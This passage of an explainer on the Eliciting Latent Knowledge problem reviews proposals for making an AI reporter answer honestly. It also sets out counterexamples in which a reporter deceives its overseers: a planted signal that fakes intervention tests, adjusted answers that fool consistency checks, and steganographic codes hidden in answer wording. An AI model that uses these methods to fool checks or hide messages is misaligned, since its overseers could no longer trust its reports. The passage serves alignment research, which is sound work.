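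Christiano and colleagues would deal with the uncertainty by training many reporters with different balances between speed and complexity, and rejecting a plan if any of them reported tampering. They think this would help in practice, since a reporter that describes a theft no person could see is unlikely to be simulating a person. The approach would still fail if every balance produced a bad reporter.

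A speed penalty can also make a model generalize badly without turning it into a table. Hubinger imagines training a model on spheres bouncing in a box, where they mostly collide with their neighbours. The simplest program checks every pair of spheres for collisions, while a faster one checks only neighbours and fails once the spheres start to mix. Similarly, a fast reporter might check only the parts of the latent state that revealed thefts in training, and miss a theft that shows up elsewhere. More varied training data would reduce this problem, but the owners can't include examples of tampering that nobody understands.

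Hubinger raises another difficulty for models that search for their own methods. The fastest *search* usually doesn't find the fastest method, because looking for it takes too long. It is more likely to find a simple one quickly. A reporter that searched this way could bring back the preference for simplicity that the builder was trying to avoid, and might simulate a person. He notes that penalties on complexity could have a similar problem, since the simplest search needn't find the simplest method.

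Hubinger doubts that a speed prior can solve such problems on its own. He thinks a stronger preference for speed would probably make AI systems safer, but he worries that it could also make them less capable. This is less of a concern for ELK than for a model trained entirely to be fast, because ARC penalizes only the reporter's computation and lets the predictor use as much as it needs.

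## Controlling which parts of the predictor the reporter uses

Penalties on complexity and computation time depend on how large or slow a reporter is. A builder could also control which parts of the predictor the reporter uses. The direct translator needs the predictor's conclusions about where the diamond is, while the human simulator needs the predicted footage. The predictor computes what happens to the diamond before it predicts the footage, so it might be possible to give the reporter access to the earlier computation but not to the footage.

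### Penalizing downstream variables

The forecast footage is the last variable the predictor computes, because nothing more is needed once it has the forecast. Christiano and colleagues find it suspicious when a reporter depends on this most "downstream" variable. The translator should instead depend on variables further "upstream", such as the ones that represent the diamond.

They suggest letting the reporter choose which of the predictor's activations it reads. Activations are the numbers that a network computes as it runs. The penalty for each question is then

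penalty = computation needed to produce those activations + the reporter's own computation

and training tries to reduce its average over all questions. This is similar to attaching a question-answering head to every layer of a network and preferring the heads on earlier layers. Without the second term, the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs, which cost nothing, and then redo all of the predictor's work for free.

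An ordinary time penalty doesn't count the predictor's inference, so the translator can reduce its penalty by reusing that inference. Here the penalty counts whatever the reporter reuses, which favors the translator if it can stop early. Suppose the predictor simulates the world one moment at a time. To answer a question about time *T*, the translator needs the simulation only up to *T*. The human simulator may need all of it, because something late in the footage could change people's minds about what happened at *T*.

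For example, a robber might put up a fake screen, take the diamond and leave, and the screen might rip much later. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has worked out that the robber takes the diamond, but the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has also worked out whether the screen rips before the video ends.

The pseudocode uses a simpler version of the penalty. The predictor draws its latent variables one after another, and each depends on the earlier ones and on a random number ε:

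*z*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*b*, *a*, *z*₁, …, *z*ᵢ₋₁, εᵢ)

Here *b* is the earlier footage and *a* is the actions. The reporter receives *b*, *a* and the random numbers instead of the latent state, and is penalized for its computation time. To find *z*₄₀, it has to compute whichever earlier variables *z*₄₀ depends on, so a single time penalty results in a larger penalty for using downstream variables. But the reporter can take any shortcut that gives the right answers in training, rather than computing the variables the way the predictor does.

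### The robber who tampers first

When the predictor is very large, each additional variable takes a lot of computation. The reporter then does best by working through the variables gradually and stopping once a better answer is no longer worth the extra computation. It also benefits from looking for an argument that settles the answer early, perhaps by running a rougher, faster simulation. If finishing the inference would take 10 billion steps, spending 100 million steps searching for such an argument is worthwhile as long as the search succeeds more than 1% of the time.

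The builder wants the reporter to stop only when it has an argument about the diamond. But the reporter can stop sooner if it answers "yes" whenever it finds that the diamond will be in the room *or* that people will believe it is. It can stop even sooner by answering "yes" as soon as it finds that people are very unlikely to become confident that the diamond is gone. People label only cases they are confident about, so such a case will almost always be labeled "yes" or not labeled at all.

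The breaker's test case is a robber who begins by hacking the camera to always show a safe diamond. The robber is very competent, leaves no clues, and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Right after the hack, it is already clear that people won't believe the diamond was stolen, but not whether the robber will take it. A reporter with the shortcut stops at this point and answers "yes".

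Suppose the video covers 60 minutes. Ignoring the cost of looking for shortcuts, the reporters need to simulate this many minutes:

| Situation | Direct translator | Ordinary human simulator | Reporter with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft at minute 20, screen rips at minute 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Camera hacked at minute 10, robber decides at minute 20 | 20 | 60 | 10 |

The shortcut can save time in training without causing any mistakes. If the robber hacks the camera but then abandons the theft, "yes" is the correct label, and the reporter has reached it ten minutes early. Training will then favour the shortcut, which gives a false answer whenever a robber goes through with the theft.

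A builder might respond by adding training cases in which a human operator hacks the camera and then tosses a coin to decide whether to take the diamond. The shortcut would get about half of these wrong. But the reporter could learn to stop once it has inferred what the *operator* will believe, and that belief would be false only if the tampering fooled the operator too. The operator's labels on their own failed for the same reason.

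Christiano and colleagues point out that this problem does not require a robber, because the vault could do the same thing itself. Its search for plans may well find this approach if tampering first is the only kind of tampering after which the reporter says the diamond is safe. In its contest announcement, the Alignment Research Center therefore told entrants to assume that a model can sometimes predict what people will believe, even when AI assists them, before it knows the truth.

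### Limiting what the reporter can read

Several contestants tried to exploit the difference between the footage and its causes without measuring how far downstream each variable is. The Alignment Research Center sorted their proposals by who or what selects the activations the reporter uses.

In one group of proposals, the reporter selects which of the predictor's activations to read for each question, and the penalty depends on its selection. The penalty could be the number of activations it reads. Alternatively, the builder could train a second model, called a reconstructor, to predict parts of the footage from the same activations. The better the reconstructor's predictions, the larger the reporter's penalty. Other proposals use an architecture that makes the reporter do large parts of its computation after receiving only a small portion of the activations.

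The counterexample of the robber who tampers first defeats these proposals in almost the same way as it defeats the downstream penalty. Working out what people will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than working out what is true. The reconstructor has a similar problem if, for example, one activation tracks whether anybody will ever become suspicious. A human simulator can get nearly everything it needs from that activation, but the activation reveals very little about what the video will look like, so the penalty for reading it is low.

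The builder could let the reporter read only a small, fixed set of activations for each question, so that it can't choose whichever ones suit a particular case. This might work in the Game of Life, where a question about one place and time may depend only on the cells nearby. But a predictor needn't store a fact in the same place every time. It could keep a list of sentences in some internal language, adding each one as it infers something new. The sentence about the diamond might be the twelfth in one case and the forty-thousandth in another, depending on unimportant details. A reporter that always reads the same few positions then couldn't answer most questions.

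Even a tidy predictor could be a problem, because the contest announcement also allows a single human concept to depend on a constant fraction of the predictor. In a very large predictor, no small set of variables is then enough to determine the concept, and penalising the number of variables the reporter uses may favour a reporter that reads only the footage.

The last option is to choose at random. The builder gives many reporters different random sets of activations and hopes that some sets contain enough to translate but not enough to simulate a person. The breaker assumes that simulation needs far fewer activations than translation. Suppose that translation needs 1,000 particular activations, that simulation needs 10 others, and that the builder keeps each activation with a probability of 99.9%. The chance that a set allows translation but not simulation is

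0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ × (1 − 0.999¹⁰) ≈ 0.37 × 0.01 ≈ 0.004

About 37% of the sets allow translation, but 99% of those also allow simulation. A builder who trained a few thousand reporters would get some that can translate but can't simulate a person, and could reject any plan that any of the reporters objected to. But if translation requires a million activations, no choice of probability raises the chance of getting a set that allows only translation above about four in a million. That chance falls further if the predictor stores what the simulator requires in several places.

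The Alignment Research Center thinks that dropping activations in correlated groups might improve these odds, but that the same counterexamples would still apply.

### Compressing the predictor's state

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and separately a contestant known only as "P", proposed using a compressor instead of selecting activations. The compressor turns the predictor's state into a shorter description *Z*. The reporter must be able to answer a large set of questions *S* from *Z*, but a reconstructor must not be able to rebuild the footage from it. The builder can encourage this by making *Z* as short as possible or by penalizing the compressor whenever the reconstructor succeeds.

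This avoids the problem of facts being stored in different places, because the compressor can search the whole state and put the fact about the diamond in a standard place. A human simulator that works from *Z* no longer has the footage it needs to infer what people will believe.

The breaker responds by moving the simulation into the compressor. The compressor has access to the whole state, including the footage, so it can compute the probability a person would give each combination of answers to *S*. It then gives likelier combinations shorter codes. For example, if people would give three combinations probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the ideal codes are one, two and two bits long. The resulting *Z* contains only information that follows from the answers, so the reconstructor can't do any better than someone who has only the answers. But the compressor has chosen the answers a person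 would give, including any mistakes.

The Alignment Research Center says that this encoding is substantially better than any that would help a direct translator, because it discards everything in the latent state that means nothing to people. But it may be impossible to compute, since the most obvious method goes through every possible world. The breaker therefore has to assume that the ideal code can be approximated with little computation and that direct translation isn't the best such approximation.

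This is an extra pessimistic assumption, and the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that compression does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder. In practice, the Center expects the best compressor to translate in some places and imitate people in others. That would still be a problem if the compressor imitated people when asked whether someone had tampered with the camera.

### Using the reporter to change the predictor

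Abram Demski's contest entry uses the reporter to change the predictor's state as well as to read it. If the reporter has correctly identified what represents the diamond, then changing that part of the state should have the consequences we would expect from moving the diamond. The test has five steps:

1. Take an example from the data and let a person question the reporter about it.
2. Choose a "what if", such as "What if the diamond had not been in the vault at noon?" A person can suggest it, or the builder can choose it at random.
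3. Make the smallest change to the predictor's latent state that leads the reporter to give the new answer.
4. Recompute everything downstream of the change.
5. Ask the reporter various other questions, and have a person judge whether the answers are plausible in the changed situation.

This is easiest to imagine if the predictor is a Bayes net. With the direct translator, the smallest change might move the diamond from the pedestal to the robber's pack. The predictor then recalculates what happens next, and the reporter answers that the diamond is still missing at one o'clock and that a visitor would find an empty pedestal.

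An ordinary human simulator reads only the footage. The smallest change that makes it answer "no" at noon might be to erase the diamond from the noon frames. The footage comes at the end of the computation, so nothing is recomputed after this change, and the later frames still show the diamond. The reporter therefore answers that the diamond vanished at noon and was back at one o'clock, which a person would find implausible.

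The person doing the checking also knows what the "what if" was, which the reporter isn't told. If they asked for a theft that leaves the footage unchanged, a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would say the diamond is safe, and the person would know this is wrong. They only need to be able to describe the theft, whereas a human operator who provides labels has to be able to carry out any theft that the training data includes.

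Judgements of plausibility could also count against honest reporters, because the predictor may know about causes that people don't, and the true consequences of a change might then look strange to them. Even so, a reporter would be suspect if its story fit only very unlikely beliefs about cause and effect.

### When facts have no fixed place

The Alignment Research Center's first counterexample is that nobody may know how to make the change. The change is relatively easy if the reporter is "local", meaning that each answer depends on a fixed set of the predictor's variables. But the example with the list of sentences has no fixed place to change. The diamond's absence could also follow from many separate sentences about the robber, the pedestal and the alarm, and changing only one of them would leave the predictor with contradictory information.

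Recomputing everything downstream is also difficult, because the predictor may not compute events in the order they happened. For example, if it infers a theft from a torn screen, the torn screen is upstream of the theft in the computation, although the screen was torn after the theft. Deleting the theft and rerunning the later steps will leave the torn screen in place with nothing to explain it.

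### A planted signal

The second counterexample is a reporter that passes every test without translating anything. It uses one part of the predictor's computation as a signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human viewer. If the signal has changed, the reporter treats the change as a coded description of a hypothetical situation, and simulates a person who has seen the footage and is answering questions about that situation.

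Suppose the message is "the robber took the diamond at noon, and the footage doesn't show it". The reporter works out what a person who believed this would say about the robber's pack, the empty pedestal and the situation at one o'clock. These answers agree with one another and with the requested change, so the checker rates them as plausible.

The test also selects this change over an honest one, because the procedure always takes the smallest change that produces the new answer. Writing a short message might alter 200 activations, while moving the diamond in a realistic way might alter 20,000. When nobody has intervened, the signal is normal and the reporter is an ordinary human simulator.

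A builder could add random noise after each intervention to destroy the message. But a message repeated in many places can survive noise that would disturb an honest representation of the diamond. Penalizing both the size of the change and its resistance to noise makes a message harder to encode, but this might not be enough when a real change has to alter a very large part of the predictor.

Experiments on language models make it more plausible that a network could read such a signal. In activation steering, researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a vector representing a concept to its activations. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to detect this and name the concept. On concepts absent from the training data, the best model detected 95.5% of the interventions and identified the concept in 71.2% of cases, with no false alarms on unaltered inputs.

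These are the two abilities that the bad reporter needs. But Fonseca Rivera trained for them directly, while the reporter would have to develop them because they help it pass a consistency test. His models also became more susceptible to steering after they learned to detect it, so noticing an intervention didn't lead them to ignore it. The networks detected steering by gradually turning many different added signals towards a shared direction in their activations, rather than through one small circuit. This suggests that a builder couldn't count on finding a planted signal by looking for a single detector.

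### Interventions on real networks

Researchers in causal abstraction already use similar tests to study how networks work. They propose a simple algorithm and look for a map from each of its variables to part of the network's activations. They then run the network on two inputs, copy the activations for one variable from the second run into the first, and let the network finish. If the output always changes as the algorithm's would under the same swap, they say that the network implements the algorithm. The map plays much the same role as a reporter in Demski's proposal, since it identifies what to change.

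This test means little without limits on the map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. Roughly, the activations must differ for different inputs, and some setting of the activations must produce each output.

They confirmed this on a task where a model has to work out who receives something, as in "Anna and Tom were in the kitchen, and Tom handed a cup to…". They found maps that passed 100% of the intervention tests on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, so the perfect score came entirely from the flexibility of the maps. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough to get a perfect score.

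This suggests limiting the reporter's complexity. But a strict limit would exclude the direct translator whenever translating is more complex than simulating a person. Sutter, Minder and their colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

Strict limits don't remove the problem, even when the right map is simple. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that linear maps, which only rotate and stretch the activations, can also find variables that a network doesn't use. Its example is the false theory that a subject's gender decides whether an English verb is singular or plural, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are".

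Suppose that one direction in the activations, *g*, is −1 for men and +1 for women and has no effect on the verb. Another direction, *n*, makes the verb plural when it is above zero, and is −0.5 for both of these singular subjects. A map can combine them into two new variables:

- *u* = (*g* + *n*) / √2
- *v* = (*n* − *g*) / √2

For "the man", *u* is −1.5/√2 and *v* is 0.5/√2. For "the woman", *u* is 0.5/√2. If we copy *u* from the run on "the woman" into the run on "the man" and convert back, *n* becomes (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5, and the verb changes to "are". This happens only because the map connects a direction that distinguishes the inputs to a separate one that controls the output, although it looks as if *u* encodes a rule that turns gender into number.

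The researchers call this a parasite feature. They trained linear maps on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, and found parasite features in both. They conclude that a feature must behave correctly under interventions to describe what the network really does, but that this isn't enough.

A planted signal in the SmartVault would work similarly, linking a change in the predictor to a set of suitable answers without using anything that represents the diamond. Demski's test is harder to pass in one respect, because a person checks many related answers instead of a single output. The parasite features don't show that a linear map could pass such a broad test. The fake-intervention reporter passes it because it contains a full model of how people reason, which a linear map couldn't supply.

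## Checking answers for consistency across situations

Demski's test checks whether a reporter's answers about one altered situation fit together. A builder could also run the predictor on many situations and compare the reporter's answers across them. Each answer might look reasonable by itself, but together they might form a pattern that a person would find strange.

Christiano and colleagues hope consistency checks will catch the human simulator, because it works out what a viewer would believe about each piece of footage separately, without checking that its answers fit together. Suppose the vault hacks the camera in two runs with almost the same actions and footage, but the picture flickers in only one. The simulator reports tampering only in that run. Someone who compares the two answers may suspect that the reporter mentions tampering only when people could have noticed it.

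### A correlation that gives the simulator away

The pattern can also be statistical. In ARC's example, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops them. Under a typical plan, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that the diamond appears safe.

Some plans have a feature, X, that looks harmless. For instance, the vault might access one location in memory repeatedly, which can corrupt nearby locations and eventually the camera feed. The predictor accounts for this effect and assigns tampering a 49% probability when X is present. People can notice X but don't know that it matters, so they still put the probability of tampering at 1%. The predictor and people both put the probability of a successful defence at 1%.

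The simulator combines these two views of the world. It takes the footage from the predictor and the explanation of the footage from the human model. If *s* is a state of affairs and *o* is what the footage shows, the simulator's probabilities are

P_sim(*s* | X) = ∑ₒ P_AI(*o* | X) × P_H(*s* | X, *o*)

Suppose that tampering and a successful defence are independent in both models. In the human model, the chance is 0.99% for tampering alone, 0.99% for a safe diamond alone, and 0.01% for both, so the diamond looks safe 1.99% of the time. When it does, a person assigns a probability of 49.75% to tampering alone, 49.75% to a safe diamond alone, and 0.5% to both.

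The predictor expects the diamond to look safe much more often, with a probability of 49% + 1% − 0.49% = 49.51%. Multiplying the person's three probabilities by this figure gives the simulator's column:

| Given X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering only | 48.51% | 24.63% |
| Diamond safe only | 0.51% | 24.63% |
| Both | 0.49% | 0.25% |
| Neither | 50.49% | 50.49% |
| Chance of both if independent | 0.49% | 6.19% |

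The diamond looks safe equally often according to both reporters, but the simulator almost never reports tampering and a safe diamond together. It reports each about 25% of the time, so if the two were unrelated, it would report both about 6% of the time. It actually reports both about 0.25% of the time, a correlation of −0.32, because a person who has one explanation for the footage doesn't need the other.

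Christiano and colleagues give the simulator's chance of both as 0.5%. This appears to be the chance given that the diamond *looks* safe, which happens only about half the time, so the overall chance would be about 0.25%. This correction makes the correlation slightly more negative, which helps their argument.

The direct translator's answers may not be exactly independent either. The vault might have the resources to tamper or to defend the diamond, but not both. Even if it could never do both, the translator's correlation would be only about −0.10. Christiano and colleagues argue that the simulator's correlation is always more negative than the translator's if the diamond looks safe more often than people expect given X.

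If the diamond looks safe *less* often than people expect, the effect reverses. For example, if the predictor's probability is 0.5% and the human estimate is 1.99%, the simulator reports both events about four times as often as independence would predict. A builder who wants to penalize the suspicious correlation must therefore first find out whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond will look safe.

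### Turning the pattern into a penalty

The proposed penalty has four steps:

1. Choose a quantity that people can describe in words and list all its possible values.
2. Have the predictor generate many situations, and ask the reporter which value best describes each one.
3. Count the answers to get a probability for each value.
4. Have a person judge how implausible these probabilities would be if the reporter were translating honestly, and add this score to the training loss.

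In the example, the quantity is a combination of four yes-or-no facts: whether X is present, whether there is tampering, whether the diamond is safe, and whether it looks safe. The frequencies of the 16 possible combinations show both the correlation and the direction of people's error about the footage.

Choosing situations at random could make this very slow. In 1,000 situations with X, the simulator would report both events two or three times, compared with about 62 if the two were independent, so the difference would be easy to detect. But if only one plan in a million has X, finding 1,000 such situations would take about a billion samples. Christiano and colleagues suggest focusing on tests likely to expose a bad reporter and looking for a more efficient way to generate situations that meet the relevant condition.

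The same method could test other beliefs, such as how likely a block is to stay where it is. A person might know only that a probability lies between 0.2 and 0.6, or that two facts are nearly independent once a third is known. An earlier comment under *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* suggested that requiring this independence might rule out the human simulator.

People's beliefs are sometimes wrong, though, and when they are, an honest reporter will fail the check. For example, people wrongly think X has no effect on tampering. The checks have to tolerate errors like this without becoming so loose that every reporter passes. Christiano and colleagues leave this problem unsolved, since they don't know how to build a working method even from a check that the honest reporter would pass perfectly.

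Unlike better labels, a consistency penalty lets the builder use situations that nobody can label, because people judge the pattern of the answers instead of deciding which answers are right. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues doesn't cover a check that the honest agent passes and the simulator fails, but training may still reward a simulator that has learned to pass the check as much as it rewards the honest agent.

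### Interrogating suspects separately

Police question two suspects separately because this makes a false alibi harder to maintain. Each suspect who is lying has to give answers that fit the other's without knowing what the other was asked. Suspects whose alibi is true can just describe what happened.

Computer scientists have studied a mathematical version of this, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a very powerful prover, who tries to convince the verifier that a claim is true. A single prover can work out the most convincing reply at each point using memory polynomial in the size of the problem. The verifier therefore can't use a single prover to establish any claim that would take more memory than that to check.

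Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced a version with several provers in 1988. The provers can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate during questioning. *Non-deterministic exponential time has two-prover interactive protocols* later proved that with two provers, the verifier can check exactly the claims whose proofs a computer could check in exponential time, even if the proof is far too long for the verifier to read.

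Christiano and colleagues compare the provers to runs of the reporter on different inputs. Each run has to answer without knowing which of exponentially many other situations the builder will compare it with. A bad reporter might need to consider many of them to keep its answers consistent. Translating honestly could then be the easiest way to pass, because honest answers would be consistent without planning. Like the speed penalty, this approach is meant to make dishonesty take more computation.

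However, the theorem relies on a carefully designed set of questions that catches false claims with high probability. Nobody has designed such questions for diamonds and cameras. People can tell whether a reporter's answers seem plausible together, but a false story might seem plausible too. The analogy gives a reason to look for better checks but doesn't show that the existing ones work.

### Faking the right correlations

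The breaker's new reporter tries to *look* consistent. It starts with the human simulator's probabilities and then corrects the patterns that would give it away:

1. Look for a feature X of the current situation that would make the simulator's answers about two other facts, Y and Z, suspiciously correlated.
2. Work out whether the simulator's correlation would be positive or negative.
3. Adjust the answers about Y and Z to push the correlation the other way, without changing what they imply about the footage.
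4. Repeat this for enough sets of facts to bring the penalty down.

In the example, Y is tampering and Z is a safe diamond. When the diamond looks safe, the ordinary simulator reports both in 0.5% of cases. The cheating reporter can raise this to about 17% and split the remaining cases evenly between tampering alone and a safe diamond alone. Over all situations with X, it then reports tampering 29% of the time, a safe diamond 29% of the time and both 8.4% of the time. Since 8.4% is 29% of 29%, the two reports are no longer correlated. The diamond still looks safe as often as before.

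The answers are still badly wrong, because the diamond is safe only 1% of the time. People can't reject the 29% figure outright, since they don't know what X does. The original labels don't help either, because people label only the cases they are confident about, and in the human model this footage is equally good evidence for tampering and for a successful defence.

The cheating reporter could seem more consistent than the direct translator. If the builder penalizes negative correlations, the cheating reporter can introduce a positive one, while the translator has to report whatever correlation exists. Christiano and colleagues want the translator to get the lowest possible penalty, but people's systematic errors make this hard to arrange. Christiano and colleagues have little idea whether this problem is fatal to the approach.

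Most of the cheating reporter's computation depends only on the human model, so a larger predictor doesn't slow it down. The exception is the second step, where it has to work out in which direction people are wrong about the footage. The obvious way to do this is to run the predictor on several situations with X, which takes a lot of compute if the predictor is enormous.

The breaker avoids this by giving the reporter a mid-sized model of the world. Suppose the human model has size *N*, the mid-sized model 2*N* and the predictor 10¹² × *N*. If the mid-sized model disagrees with people about how often the diamond will look safe, people are probably wrong. If each run takes one step per node, running the mid-sized model 1,000 times takes about 2,000*N* steps. A direct translator that reads only a millionth of the predictor's nodes still needs 1,000,000*N* steps, which is 500 times as many.

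### How strong the counterexample is

Christiano and colleagues give two general reasons to expect that a bad reporter can win this "look consistent game". First, several incompatible stories can usually fit the same evidence, and people choose between them partly by assuming that simple theories which have worked before will keep working. Consistency alone is therefore usually not enough to determine the truth, which it would be if no cheating strategy existed. Second, the game depends mainly on how people think, so in some possible worlds a reporter could probably play it well without doing more work as the predictor grows.

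They call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check could quite possibly give direct translation a large speed advantage. Their cheating method is only a rough sketch aimed at one family of checks. To be sure it defeats a particular proposal, somebody would have to specify both the checks and the method precisely and verify that the bad reporter gets a low loss.

The mid-sized model is also an extra assumption. It must be able to detect the human errors that matter, and including it makes the reporter more complex. A builder might be able to find tests based on effects that only the full predictor can model. The cheating reporter would then have to run the predictor several times for each answer, and translation could take less computation. ARC doesn't know how to find such tests in general and would leave finding them to skilled people, as with hard questions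 for the speed penalty.

There is an older version of the breaker's argument in the comment on conditional independence. Suppose that *r*(*p*, ω) is the score people give to a set of reported probabilities *p* after seeing the footage ω. A reporter can choose

*p** = argmaxₚ E[*r*(*p*, ω)]

where the expectation uses the predictor's forecast of the footage. By definition, no other reporter can get a higher expected score from the same information. The comment estimates that this strategy is about as simple as human simulation, but might take slightly more computation. A better check therefore can't make honesty score higher than the best way of pleasing the judge. It can only make that strategy more expensive, or make honest translation part of it.

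### Small changes in the world

Other checks compare situations that are nearly the same. Sam Marks's contest entry starts with a robber who puts a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond still in place. In the version that the Alignment Research Center describes, the robber makes a series of attempts in which the screen takes 1 second to go up, then 0.5 seconds, then 0.25 seconds, and so on.

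The ninth attempt takes about 3.9 milliseconds and the tenth about 2. If the camera takes 300 frames a second, the frames are 3.3 milliseconds apart. The camera will catch the screen going up in the ninth attempt, but the robber can fit the tenth between two frames. The world changes very little between these two attempts, and the direct translator's answers hardly change either. The human simulator answers that the diamond is gone in the first nine attempts and that it is safe in the tenth.

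This happens because the simulator works backwards from the footage to the world. Even if small changes in the world cause only small changes in the footage, the reverse needn't be true. For example, a runner's position on a circular 400-metre track changes smoothly with the distance they have covered. But if we use only their position to work out how much of the current lap they have run, the answer jumps from almost 400 metres to zero at the starting line.

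Marks therefore proposed penalizing reporters whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little. The simplest way is to find pairs of situations in which the predictor's activations are very close and compare the reporter's answers. The questions should be ones whose answers people expect to change smoothly, such as where an object is or which way it is facing.

The counterexample is again the predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences, such as "The diamond is in the robber's pack". Inserting "not" barely changes the stored text but reverses its meaning, so the direct translator has to change its answer about where the diamond is. If the footage stays the same, the simulator's answer does too, so the penalty favours the simulator.

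A builder could train the predictor to use a smoother representation, for example one in which small changes to the activations lead to small changes in the footage or in what happens next. It is unclear whether such a representation always exists. Physical events can also be abrupt. A ball sliding without friction towards a hill one metre high needs a speed of about 4.43 metres per second to get over the top. At 4.42 it slides back, and at 4.44 it ends up on the other side. An honest reporter's answer about where the ball will be a few seconds later has to change abruptly, even if the predictor represents the ball's speed smoothly.

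The Alignment Research Center hasn't found a definition of continuity that solves these problems, or even one that makes the direct translator more continuous than the simulator. Christiano had considered the idea before the contest, with the example of a camera that shows a cat. The simulator gives the same answer for a real cat and a perfect fake, but a very different answer if the fake has a visible flaw. He thought relying on closeness in the AI's internal state would require "very brittle" assumptions.

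He also considered describing small changes in words, such as "suppose the camera turned slightly to the left". Let *t* be a change like this, *s*′ a state of the AI's model, and *c* the translation into the human model. If *f*′ and *f* apply the change in the AI's model and the human model, then an honest translation should satisfy

*c*(*f*′(*t*, *s*′)) ≈ *f*(*t*, *c*(*s*′))

Changing the situation and then translating it should give nearly the same result as translating first and then making the change. This doesn't require nearby activations to represent nearby situations. But the builder has to learn how to change the AI's internal model to represent a turned camera, and Christiano couldn't find a way to do this without relying on the footage, as the human simulator does.

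### Selecting reporters that agree

Several contestants suggested training many reporters, with different data or different random starting points, and keeping the ones that agree with most of the others. This would help if honest reporters agreed with one another while dishonest ones went wrong in different ways. But human simulators all imitate the same kind of person, so they can also agree closely.

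Suppose that training produces 95 human simulators and 5 direct translators, and the AI controlling the vault plans a theft that nobody could detect. The 95 simulators answer that the diamond is safe, and the 5 translators answer that it is gone. A rule that favours agreement discards the translators. If training already favours simulators, this rule will tend to strengthen that bias. If training produces no translators, the rule has no honest model to select.

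Christiano and colleagues would instead reject the plan if even one reporter objected, as with reporters trained at different balances of speed and complexity. The main difficulty is therefore getting at least one translator into the group, and the builder can try many kinds of data, network and penalty, even if some might favour the simulator. The researchers would also train some reporters on data withheld from the predictor, so that the predictor is less certain about what human evaluators can detect.

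This rule stops working if the builder rewards reporters for raising alarms or for differing from one another. A reporter could then earn its reward by reporting thefts that never happened, so its alarm would no longer be evidence that it had read anything in the predictor.

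## Rewarding answers for the information they carry

A human simulator's answers reflect little of what the predictor has worked out. If two plans lead to identical footage but only one keeps the diamond safe, the human simulator gives the same answers about both, while the direct translator's answers differ.

Some contestants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The reward could depend on how hard the answers are to predict, or on how much they change when the predictor's state changes. This is almost the opposite of Marks's continuity penalty, which counts against a reporter whose answers change too easily.

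### Using the latent state as a random seed

Footage often leaves people undecided between several explanations. A bad reporter can estimate how likely a person would consider each one, then pick one at random with those probabilities, using the predictor's latent state as the random seed. Its answers then change when the latent state changes, but they have nothing to do with what the latent state represents. They still match the training labels, because one explanation has nearly all of the probability whenever people are confident enough to label a case.

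This reporter can easily earn more than an honest one. If an answer is "yes" with probability *p*, its unpredictability in bits is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

In the earlier example of the harmless-looking feature X, the diamond is safe in only about 2% of the situations where it looks safe, but a person puts the chance at about 50%. The direct translator's answers carry about 0.14 bits each, while the random ones carry a full bit.

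The Alignment Research Center points out that if simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, then so is simulating a person and adding a random choice. This counterexample requires no new assumption about the world, so the best of these proposals received honorable mentions rather than prizes.

### Answers that help another AI

Random answers may contain a lot of information about the latent state, but in a form that is nearly useless. If the reporter scrambles a million activations into one seed, another model will struggle to work back from the answers to the activations. An honest answer such as "the diamond is in the robber's pack" is much easier to use. The most common idea among the contest's prizewinners was to reward answers that help an auxiliary AI with some task. It usually went like this:

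1. The reporter answers questions about a situation that the predictor has processed.
2. The auxiliary AI reads the answers and tries to guess the predictor's activations.
3. Training rewards the reporter for answers that make the guess better.

Other contestants proposed having the auxiliary AI predict later footage, tamper with sensors, or defend them. It might receive only a few answers, or it might question the reporter until it had a complete picture in human terms. The Alignment Research Center considers the idea most plausible if the auxiliary AI has limited computation, because it then can't unscramble a seed.

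Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar proposed making the predictor depend on the reporter's answers. The predictor's first half works out what is happening, and its second half has to forecast the rest of the video by asking the reporter questions. If a good forecast requires superhuman understanding, a reporter that simulates a person will leave out information the second half needs, and the forecasts will be worse. The reporter also trains on questions that people have answered, to keep its language close to ordinary English.

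They acknowledge that this could make the predictor less competitive, because everything it uses for its forecast has to pass through human language. The loss in competitiveness is small only if a summary in human terms is enough to predict well, and in ARC's ontology mismatch it isn't. The second half might also ask what the original input was and do all the forecasting itself.

### Messages hidden in ordinary answers

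The reporter and the auxiliary AI could develop a code that hides messages in ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography. For example, "The diamond is still there" could mean that a certain activation is positive, and "The diamond's still there" that it is negative. The reporter could also encode messages in its answers to questions whose answers people don't know, since no label would show that an answer was wrong.

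Suppose the reporter answers ten yes-or-no questions that the footage leaves open. The true answers don't depend on one another, and each is "yes" 90% of the time. Suppose also that there are 16 equally natural ways to word each answer, which is enough for four bits:

| Reporter | Bits per answer | Bits in ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human simulator, fixed wording | 0 | 0 |
| Direct translator, fixed wording | 0.47 | 4.7 |
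| "Yes" and "no" used as a code, fixed wording | 1 | 10 |
| Human simulator with a code in the wording | 4 | 40 |
| Code in both | 5 | 50 |

Honest answers would carry as much information as coded ones only if "yes" and "no" were equally likely and no answer helped to predict another. Limiting the auxiliary AI's computation doesn't help, because a code can be very simple. For instance, each answer could give the sign of one activation. The Alignment Research Center believes that reporters can essentially always communicate in these ways, and gave only honorable mentions to proposals that simple codes could defeat.

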